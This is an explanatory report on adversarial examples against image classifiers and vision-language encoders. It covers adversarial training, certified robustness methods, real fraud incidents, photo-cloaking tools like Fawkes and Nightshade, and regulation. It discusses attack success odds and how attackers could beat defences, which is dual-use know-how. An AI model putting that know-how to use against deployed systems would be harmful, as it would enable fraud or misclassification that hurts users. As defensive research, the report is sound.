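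If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the formula predicts. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The perturbation budget is supposed to be small enough that the true label doesn't change, but these results show that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. Published robust accuracies therefore somewhat understate how close the best models are to human accuracy.

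However, all three participants were members of the research team. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack, since the attack targeted the network rather than them. The effect explains only part of the gap, because people could still recognise the object in nearly three quarters of the images that fooled the model.

### Little new at the top since 2024

Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. Researchers still compare new methods with old ones. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes a task to design a better adversarial training procedure. Its adversarial baselines are Mądry and colleagues' method, TRADES, and two methods from 2020. The lack of new records fits the prediction of slow returns, but it may also mean that researchers have moved on to other problems,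 such as how to harden the encoders that many newer systems share.

### Hardening CLIP encoders

Many VLMs and robots use a public vision encoder such as CLIP. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, point out that a weakness in such an encoder spreads to every system built on it. Hardening one encoder could therefore protect many systems. Adversarial training from scratch would be very expensive at this scale, so *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) recommends fine-tuning, which means training an existing encoder further for a comparatively short time.

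*FPT-Noise* (2025) describes two widely used methods. TeCoA attacks labelled images from one dataset and trains the encoder to match them to the right captions again. FARE needs no labels. It trains the new encoder $f_\theta$ to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original encoder $f_0$ gives the unaltered one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

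Because the embeddings stay close to the originals, a language model that already works with CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes the encoder once, swaps it into LLaVA, an open VLM, and tests the result on classification, captioning and questions about images.

Training on adversarial examples still gives limited protection. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP encoder on attacked web images and their captions. Averaged over 14 datasets, its accuracy was 56.07% on clean images and 33.62% on attacked ones, so it kept about 60% of its correct answers. But these attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, while the attacks on commercial VLMs used 8/255 or 16/255. The results don't show that the encoder would withstand changes that large.

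Fine-tuning also makes the encoder worse at ordinary tasks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared robust and ordinary versions of CLIP on classification, segmentation and question answering with difficult natural images, and the robust version did worse in most cases. A company that installs a robust encoder may therefore make its product harder to attack but less reliable in everyday use.

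### Attacks unlike those in training

The min–max objective covers only the perturbations the designer chose. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of ε = 8/255 changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 127 steps, and a printed patch can change every value in its area by any amount. Robust accuracy at the L∞ limit is therefore weak evidence of robustness to L2 attacks or patches.

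Adversarial training can even make a model worse at handling changes outside the budget. In an example from RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy simulated fog, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained models. But Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across all the types of image corruption in that collection.

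Experiments with text classifiers suggest that adversarial training gives some protection against attacks it didn't include. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk, describes models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters trained against an attacker who adds text to the end of a message. The training still helped when the attacker searched for twice as many steps. When the attacker put the text in the middle of the message, it helped the smaller models much less, though larger models coped better. Doubling the computation for adversarial training forced the attacker to double theirs, but the defender was already using orders of magnitude more than the attacker.

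Designers could train on larger perturbations and on several kinds of attack at once. This takes more computation, and larger perturbations are more likely to change what an image really shows, in which case the model would learn a wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that this already happens in training with perturbations of 8/255.

### How often an attacker can try

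An attack that rarely works may still be enough for someone who can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a 5% chance per attempt, 14 attempts succeed about half the time and 59 attempts succeed about 95% of the time.

Repeated attempts on the same image are usually not independent, because some images are much harder to attack than others. In an example from RobustBench's documentation, a robust model classified 46 images correctly before any attack. One attack fooled the model on 19 of them. A second attack, run on the remaining 27, succeeded on only one. If the second attack had been as strong as the first and independent of it, it would have succeeded on about 11.

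In an extreme case, 5% of images always fool the model and the other 95% never do. An attacker who makes 59 attempts on one randomly chosen image still has only a 5% chance of success. But an attacker who tries 59 different random images again has about a 95% chance that at least one works. The formula therefore fits an attacker who can choose the picture, such as someone spreading a fake photograph, better than one who has to alter a particular stop sign.

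AutoAttack makes the record CIFAR-10 model misclassify about 21% of the images it would otherwise get right. An attacker with full access who tries three of these images at random would find one that works about half the time, and one who tries 13 would succeed about 96% of the time. They could do this on their own computer and submit only the image that works. An attacker who has to test images on the live system faces worse odds if the operator blocks accounts after a few suspicious images, but can learn from each failure to improve the next attempt.

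## What can be proved about a classifier's robustness?

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit will alter a model's classification of a particular image, so it also covers attacks that haven't been invented yet. Researchers can now certify large ImageNet classifiers, but only against changes much smaller than those that fool commercial models, or against a single patch of limited size.

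### What a certificate claims

If a classifier $g$ has a certified radius $R$ at image $x$, then $g(x+\delta) = g(x)$ for every change $\delta$ smaller than $R$ in the chosen norm. The label can still be wrong, since a classifier that labels every picture "bus" has an infinite certified radius at every image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

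For a given model and budget, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a proof covers 35% of the images and the best attack leaves 45% correct, nobody knows whether the 10% that survive the attack but lack a proof have adversarial versions.

A certificate can also help when an image may already have been altered. If the received image has a certified radius of 1 and the attacker changed it by less than 1, the classifier would have given the original the same answer.

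*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) divides certification methods into three families: randomised smoothing, Lipschitz networks, and relaxation methods such as bound propagation.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes any classifier, runs it on many noisy copies of an image, and returns the most common prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight robustness guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

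1. Train an ordinary classifier on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, so that it learns to recognise noisy pictures.
2. Add fresh noise to the image 100 times, classify each copy, and take the most common label as the candidate.
3. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
4. From that count, calculate a value $p$ that the label's true probability exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
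5. If $p$ is above one half, return the label with the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "panda". Then $p$ is 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33, and the certified L2 radius is about 1.16.

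The proof considers the classifier for which "panda" would lose votes fastest as the attacker changes the image. This classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the change. Even then, "panda" keeps 91% of the vote after a change of L2 size 0.5 and 63% after a change of 1.0, and its share doesn't fall to 50% until 1.16. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size.

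The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, which may be as easy to fool as before. The procedure also has at most a 0.1% chance per image of returning a radius that is too large.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force the classifier to abstain by making the vote nearly even, using a change within the certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that certifies images nearly ten times as fast.

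### The square root of the dimension

A radius of 1.16 sounds large when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the L2 norm adds up the changes to all the values. If an attacker changes each of $d$ values by ε, the L2 size of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. To guarantee that no such change matters, ε can be at most

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0030 \approx \frac{0.76}{255}$$

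for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This is less than a tenth of the usual 8/255, and less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The certificate does cover larger changes to fewer values. For example, an attacker could change about 1,370 of the 150,528 values by 8 steps each without altering the answer.

Covering every change of 8/255 would take an L2 radius of about 12. More noisy copies would hardly help. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, $p$ would be 0.99993 and the radius only 3.8σ. To reach 12, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures stay recognisable under stronger noise than small ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 3.2 would still make them unrecognisable.

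The choice of σ also balances radius against accuracy. In 2019, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. The best one for a radius of 3.0 had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Another approach is to build a network whose output can't change quickly as its input changes. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $K$, changing the input by an L2 distance of $r$ moves the output by at most $Kr$. For a classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of its score, the certified radius is therefore the size of the score divided by $K$. For example, a score of 2 and a $K$ of 4 give a radius of 0.5. This calculation doesn't use sampling, so it has no sampling error.

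Smoothing works in a similar way. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that, with noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's share of the vote can change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of L2 distance. In the example above, this value starts at 2.33 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so the image must change by an L2 distance of at least 1.16 for the value to reach zero, where the vote is even.

The difficulty is finding a small enough $K$. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but if each of ten layers can double a change, the bound is 1,024, even if no real change grows that much. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. This let them train networks of up to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, their best network has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at an L2 radius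 of 1.0. The previous best Lipschitz network in their comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy at that radius.

### Bound propagation on a small network

Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and calculates what range each later value can take. Consider a network with two inputs, both 0.5, and a budget of 0.1, so each input can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two neurons, $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$, each followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is

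$$s = \text{ReLU}(a) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(b) - 0.5,$$

and the network answers "panda" if $s$ is positive. For the original input, $s$ is 0.5.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each value. Here $a$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $b$ between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU$(b)$ is at most 0.2. The score is therefore at least $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, which is too low to prove robustness. This bound is too pessimistic because it combines two cases that can't occur together. For $a$ to be 0.8, both inputs must be 0.4, but for $b$ to be 0.2, $x_1$ must be 0.6.

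CROWN, a more precise method, keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. A ReLU isn't a straight line, so CROWN encloses it between two. For $b$ between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU$(b)$ is never above $0.5b + 0.1$. Substituting this line gives

$$s \ge (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 0.2 - 0.5 = 2x_2 - 0.7.$$

Since $x_2$ is at least 0.4, the score is at least 0.1. This proves that the answer stays "panda" for every change within the budget. With a budget of 0.15, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.1, and this time a real adversarial example exists, at $x_1 = 0.65$ and $x_2 = 0.35$.

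In a deep network, the straight lines introduce some error at every neuron whose input could be either negative or positive, so CROWN may fail to prove a true claim. A complete verifier then picks one of these neurons and splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign of its input. The ReLU is exactly a straight line in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier continues splitting until it has a proof, finds an adversarial example or runs out of time. With 50 uncertain neurons there can be $2^{50}$ cases, or about $10^{15}$, although good bounds rule out most of them early.

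### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual verification competition tests these tools on the same problems and comparable hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation, adjustable lines and case splitting, won the main track. The close runner-up was vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool.

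Results on image classifiers depended heavily on the network and the size of the change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these involved changing only a single pixel. On two mid-sized CIFAR-100 networks, it proved robustness in 127 of 200 cases and found adversarial examples in another 33, within 100 seconds each. On traffic-sign classifiers with weights restricted to +1 and −1, no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 36.

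Vision transformers remain difficult to verify. The competition used two with about 70,000 parameters each, compared with 25 million in ResNet-50. The perturbation budget was only 1/255 on CIFAR-10 images, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. This set would rarely expose a false proof, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had filtered out most cases with adversarial examples.

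Verifiers can have bugs, and even the winner gave one incorrect answer. A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. The rounding can matter if the score is very close to the boundary.

### Covering up a patch

A small certified radius does not protect against a printed patch, so PatchCleanser (2022) covers parts of the image instead. The designer chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely covers a patch of the assumed size, wherever it appears.

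The system classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the labels are the same, it returns that label. If some differ from the majority, it takes each masked picture that got a minority label and adds every other mask in turn. If all the new labels for one of these pictures match its original label, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

To certify an unaltered picture, the designer checks that the classifier labels it correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that covers it leaves only clean pixels visible, so the label under that mask is right and stays right when the system adds any other mask. A wrong label under a different mask can't stay unchanged in the same test, because one of the added masks will cover the patch and restore the right label. The proof holds for any patch pattern and position.

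*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* reports that PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, or about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

*CertMask* (2025) still treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art, but *MRCert* (2026) uses a newer masking method, PatchCURE, as its baseline, so 62.1% may no longer be the record.

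Larger patches are harder to certify against. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that the certified accuracy of its method falls almost linearly as the patch grows.

The classifier also has to recognize masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of German traffic-sign images with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Training the network on masked images raised this to 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The test took 666 forward passes per image, one for each of 36 masks and their 630 pairs. The study used only digital patches.

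### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

| Benchmark | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | not given | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | not given | 66.04% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | none |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | 57.0% | not given | 41.2% |
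| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 (Lipschitz network) | 41.0% | not given | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 (smoothing, 2019) | 57% | not given | 37% |
| ImageNet | One patch, 2% of pixels | 83.9% | not given | 62.1% |

*Each row is a different model. Certified results come from Ladner and colleagues (L∞), Hu and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues (L2), and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) (patch). Results under attack come from Croce and colleagues.*

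At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified network is less accurate on unaltered images than the best adversarially trained network is on attacked ones. Someone who needs a classifier that usually works, even under attack, would therefore choose the adversarially trained one.

Part of the gap arises because the verifier runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a budget of 2/255. The wider network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the other. But the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the wider network's images and only 6.58% of the other's, so the wider network may be more robust. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of cases timed out, so faster verification would hardly improve the certified accuracy of 35.49%.

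On ImageNet, even the 2019 smoothed classifier certifies more images at a radius of 1.0 than the 2026 Lipschitz network does, but the smoothed classifier's guarantee is probabilistic and takes far more computation per image.

### Where a certificate is useful

Certificates are most useful when a system has few inputs and its designers can state the exact range of each. One set of problems in the competition uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the position of the other aircraft. Several tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of about two minutes each, although some cases had originally taken days. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings, because aviation authorities require strong evidence before they approve such software. Several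 tools also settled all 62 of those cases.

A camera image has many more inputs, and the physical changes that matter are hard to express as a small norm. If a picture has a sharp vertical edge between black and white, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels, or 672 colour values, by the full range. That change has an L2 size of about 26, more than 20 times the certified radius of 1.16, yet hardly anyone would notice it. A slight rotation has a similar effect. A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels that changes each value by half the range has an L2 size of about 28.

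Researchers can certify robustness to some physical changes directly by calculating which pixel values those changes can produce. In the competition's MetaRoom problems, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 93 of 100 cases in which a camera moves or turns. But the movements are tiny. One example is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 25 mph covers in about a millionth of a second.

Patch certificates come closer to covering physical attacks, but they assume a single patch of limited size. Eykholt and colleagues attacked stop signs with several separate stickers, so a mask over one would leave the others visible. The wrap on the Toyota covered the whole car, so a mask large enough to hide the wrap would also hide the car.

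## Do real attackers use these methods, and why do vulnerable systems stay in use?

Criminals have stolen millions of dollars by getting past face-recognition checks, but the recorded cases involve wigs and fake video, not optimised perturbations. The best-documented users of optimised perturbations outside research are people trying to protect their own photographs and artwork. Companies therefore have little recorded damage from these perturbations to react to, which is one of several reasons vulnerable systems stay in use.

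### What the records contain

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, separates real incidents from exercises by researchers and security teams. In the July 2026 version, 18 of the case studies numbered 0 to 66 are incidents. Most involve stolen credentials, malicious software or chatbots, and four involve attempts to get past an image-recognition system.

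| Case | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Hijacked camera feed in a face-recognition check | $77 million collected by fraud |
| California unemployment benefits, 2020–2021 | Forged driving licences with photographs of the fraudster in wigs | At least $3.4 million paid out |
| Phishing websites, 2022 | Brand logos edited by hand | One classifier fooled, but other components flagged the sites |
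| ProKYC, 2024 | Forged documents and deepfake selfie videos, sold as a tool | No losses given |

*Incidents from MITRE.*

In the California case, the face-matching software correctly matched the man's selfie to the photo on the licence he submitted. He wore the same wig in both pictures. The system failed because it accepted the licence, which was forged. He filed at least 180 false claims and was sentenced to six years and nine months in prison.

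In the Shanghai fraud, the attackers used a virtual camera app to submit a generated video, according to Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, which republishes the case. A MITRE (2023) fact sheet describes the fraud as an "adversarial attack", which could suggest a computed perturbation. The software apparently recognised the victim's face as intended, but did not detect that no live person was in front of the camera. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy could have failed in the same way.

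The phishing case is the closest to an adversarial example because the altered logos fooled an image classifier, but the attackers seem to have edited the logos by hand. MITRE rates this kind of manual modification as "realized", its label for techniques seen in real incidents. It rates optimisation-based white-box, black-box and transfer attacks as only "demonstrated".

Some of the exercises used attacks closer to those in the research literature. In 2020 a Microsoft team tested an unreleased product with a program that kept altering an image to make the model misclassify it. The same year, a MITRE team used a physical attack to make a commercial face-identification service give a wrong answer that the team had chosen. These exercises show that the methods can work on products, but not that criminals use them. Many drivers who want to avoid a camera use the simpler method of covering their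 number plates.

### Nine thousand uncertain web pages

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched another public collection, the AI Incident Database, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. That search is now more than three years old. They also asked a security company for data from the phishing detector in MITRE's case.

In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found techniques that attackers had known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages, so others can check this finding.

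However, the sample was drawn from cases the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss pages where an attacker's perturbation made the detector confidently wrong. The study is strong evidence that simple tricks cause trouble for a working detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their conference slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

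### Why attackers seldom need an invisible change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that an attacker could harm only by making a change nobody can see, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter, but viewers don't mind a cropped picture or an added border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

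Attackers have more reason to use subtle adversarial methods against face recognition at a guarded entrance, because a strange disguise would attract attention. But a banned person only needs a disguise that looks like a real face, since the guards don't know what every banned person normally looks like. If the attacker has to pass as a particular employee, a good prosthetic mask would fool both the guard and the camera, while patterned glasses would fool only the camera.

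In their best-known example, an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against any model, but most of the sticker designs in the test of four commercial cars failed. Designers of self-driving cars also have to plan for signs that have blown over or were never put up. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier is better if it resists tiny perturbations but recognises fewer ordinary signs.

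They do accept that a less noticeable change can help, because the attacker can deny it more easily and may be able to use it for longer before being caught. Subtlety matters most when a person looks at the same picture and would question a more obvious change. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI assistants have created this situation, because users who ask about a photograph see no sign that the model is interpreting it as a different one. Hardly anyone asked an AI assistant to check photographs in 2018. The objection is still convincing for road signs and spam, but much less so for assistants.

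### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the method that works for the least money and effort, but researchers rarely measure either. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The papers usually counted queries to the target model instead.

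A 2021 contest showed why the number of queries can be a misleading measure of an attack. Participants had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-place team was the first to submit a solution, and the winning team was the last. An attacker who is short of time might prefer the third-place team's approach.

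The number of attacks also affects the choice of method. Suppose it costs $F$ to develop a method, each attempt costs $c$, and a share $p$ of attempts succeed. With $n$ attempts, each success costs on average

$$\frac{F/n + c}{p}.$$

In an invented example, a fraudster edits pictures by hand for $2 each and succeeds 20% of the time, so each success costs $10. An optimised attack costs $5,000 to develop and 10 cents per picture, and succeeds half the time. Each success then costs about $1,000 with ten pictures but 30 cents with 100,000. The optimised attack becomes cheaper per success after about 1,020 attempts, which illustrates why the lack of recorded attacks may not last. One skilled person can develop a tool and sell it to many others, as ProKYC's makers did with deepfakes.

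### What practitioners report

Kathrin Grosse has run the largest surveys on this subject. She presented one survey, of 139 industry practitioners, at a research seminar in July 2022. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, practitioners apparently didn't see most attacks in the research literature as a problem. People from industry at the seminar repeatedly said, "Real attackers guess".

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) and compared their use of AI with the assumptions behind six widely studied types of attack. All six types were possible in some of the systems, but researchers studying them often assumed the attacker had information that an outsider would rarely have.

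An earlier interview study suggests that many companies would struggle to notice an attack. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for a 2020 paper, and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. People without such tools can't say much about how often attacks happen. All these samples are small and leave out the attackers.

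### What missing records can show

A misread photograph may leave no trace, whereas a $77 million fraud leaves a loss in the victim's accounts that gives investigators a reason to look for the cause. If a shopping assistant recommends the wrong watch, the buyer sees an ordinary picture and a plausible answer. The phishing logos became a known incident only because researchers went through a company's logs. Even when a company finds an attack, it may prefer not to publish it.

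The number of recorded cases is also very small. If half of all attacks on image recognition used optimised perturbations, and MITRE's four cases were a random sample, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four used them. If a quarter of attacks did, the chance would be 32%. The sample also isn't random, since it over-represents cases that led to large losses or court proceedings.

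The records are more informative about severe harm. If altered signs had caused a series of fatal crashes, investigators would probably have found stickers at the scene. If criminals had stolen large sums with perturbed images, banks would have been looking for the method. The absence of such cases is therefore good evidence against frequent, large and visible damage so far, but poor evidence about small frauds or manipulated answers from AI assistants, which few people can notice.

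### People who cloak their own pictures

Some people do use gradients in practice, to stop AI developers from using their pictures. Fawkes, a program from the University of Chicago, appeared in 2020 and alters photographs before their owner posts them. It looks for a change δ that moves the photograph's embedding toward that of a different person:

$$\min_\delta \; \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_{\text{other}})\big\| \quad\text{subject to a limit on visible change,}$$

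where φ is a face encoder. A company that collects the altered photographs and trains on them then links the owner's name to the wrong region of the embedding space. A new, unaltered photograph of the owner falls somewhere else, and the system doesn't recognise it. Strictly speaking this is poisoning, because the altered images work through training.

Fawkes's developers reported at least 95% protection, and complete success against face-recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. By 2021 people had downloaded the program more than 500,000 times. That year Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that the protection would not last, because a user alters a photograph once and can't change the copies that others have already collected. They found that a face-recognition company could defeat it by waiting for a better encoder, or by training one on images altered with the same public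 program.

In most research on adversarial examples, the company publishes its model and the attacker then adapts to it. People who cloak their photographs are in the attacker's position but have to go first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this order gives the defender a large advantage.

Glaze, released by the same laboratory in 2023, alters a painting so that an image generator trained on it learns a different style, such as Jackson Pollock's, instead of the artist's own. Its developers consulted more than 1,000 artists and reported that it disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time. In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and similar tools against simple countermeasures, including ordinary software for enlarging images, and found in a user study that such methods got around all the protections.

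Nightshade, also from Chicago, is designed to go further and damage the generator. An altered picture of a dog might look normal to people but resemble a cat to the model. Fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, produces for a prompt. The 2025 paper "LightShed" reported that its tool detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of their effect.

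Artists therefore can't rely on these tools for lasting protection. The tools can still make unauthorised training more expensive, which is Nightshade's stated aim. A company that collects billions of pictures has to detect and clean the altered ones, and some companies may not bother.

### Why companies keep vulnerable systems

The most direct reason is that known defences make ordinary performance worse. On ImageNet, adversarially trained models lost an average of 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, while the best one in RobustBench kept about 59.7% accuracy under attack, compared with zero for an ordinary model. If an attacker alters a share $a$ of all images, the hardened model makes fewer mistakes overall only if

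$$59.7\,a > 8.5\,(1-a),$$

which means that $a$ must be above about 12.5%. Few services face attacks on one image in eight. If a mistake caused by an attacker costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one image in 7,000. This could justify hardening a system that controls access to a secure building but probably not one that sorts holiday photographs. Both thresholds assume an attacker with full access. Against weaker attackers, an ordinary model does better than zero, so hardening it gains less.

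A developer who retrains a model every few months also has to pay the roughly eightfold computing cost of adversarial training each time.

Companies can't completely fix this vulnerability, even if they are willing to pay for it. Programmers can often fix an ordinary security flaw by changing a few lines of code, but an adversarial example doesn't lead them to a faulty line. If they block one altered image, the attacker can compute another. This makes it harder to act on a report from outside researchers, such as the one xAI left unanswered.

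Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) ask why a company would invest in unreliable defences for a system so easy to break. They answer that a defence only has to make attacks more expensive, since no system can resist an attacker without limits. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers are of this kind. These defences usually fail academic tests, and rightly so if the designers claimed security against everyone. An operator may still find one worthwhile if it is cheap and stops most fraudsters.

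Many companies also can't fix the weakness themselves, because it lies in a public vision encoder or a rented model that they didn't train. MITRE says the largest shared models are too expensive for most organisations to train. These companies may therefore have to wait for the model's developer to fix it.

Other safeguards make some of these weaknesses tolerable. Facebook's spam system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few cases reach the deep-learning models at the end. A spammer has to get past every layer and gets no immediate verdict, which makes it hard to learn from each attempt. In the phishing case, other components caught the pages that fooled the logo classifier. The operator of such a system may reasonably spend its money elsewhere. This reasoning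 doesn't apply to an assistant that passes a single model's answer straight to the user.

The remaining reason vulnerable systems stay in use is weak demand for robust ones. Buyers can compare products by price, speed and ordinary accuracy, but few can measure robust accuracy. The harm also often falls on someone other than the buyer. If an assistant mistakes one public figure for another, the person it names is harmed, while the company that chose the model may lose nothing. Without liability or a binding rule, the company has little financial reason to choose a robust model that is less accurate in ordinary use.

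### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples. It doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, so a provider could argue that layered checks or monitoring are enough and that adversarial training would reduce accuracy too much.

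These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The list of biometric uses leaves out software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, so a check like the one in the California fraud would not count as high-risk just because it uses biometrics.

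The AI Act mostly leaves road vehicles to the EU's rules on vehicle approval. Article 15 does not apply to them directly, although the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. For cybersecurity, the approval rules rely on UN Regulation 155, which requires a manufacturer to show that it has a system for identifying risks, testing its protections and monitoring attacks over a vehicle's life. This requirement has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024.

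UN Regulation 155, from 2020, lists threats that manufacturers must consider. One is false sensor information, and the regulation's example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could treat a sticker on a road sign as a similar threat, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for adversarial signs. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own compliance with federal safety standards.

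A new Product Liability Directive will make liability in the EU stricter for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability to an injured person just because an attacker helped cause the damage. But the directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, not a bad purchase or a damaged reputation, so it gives carmakers a stronger reason to prevent attacks than it gives the makers of shopping assistants.

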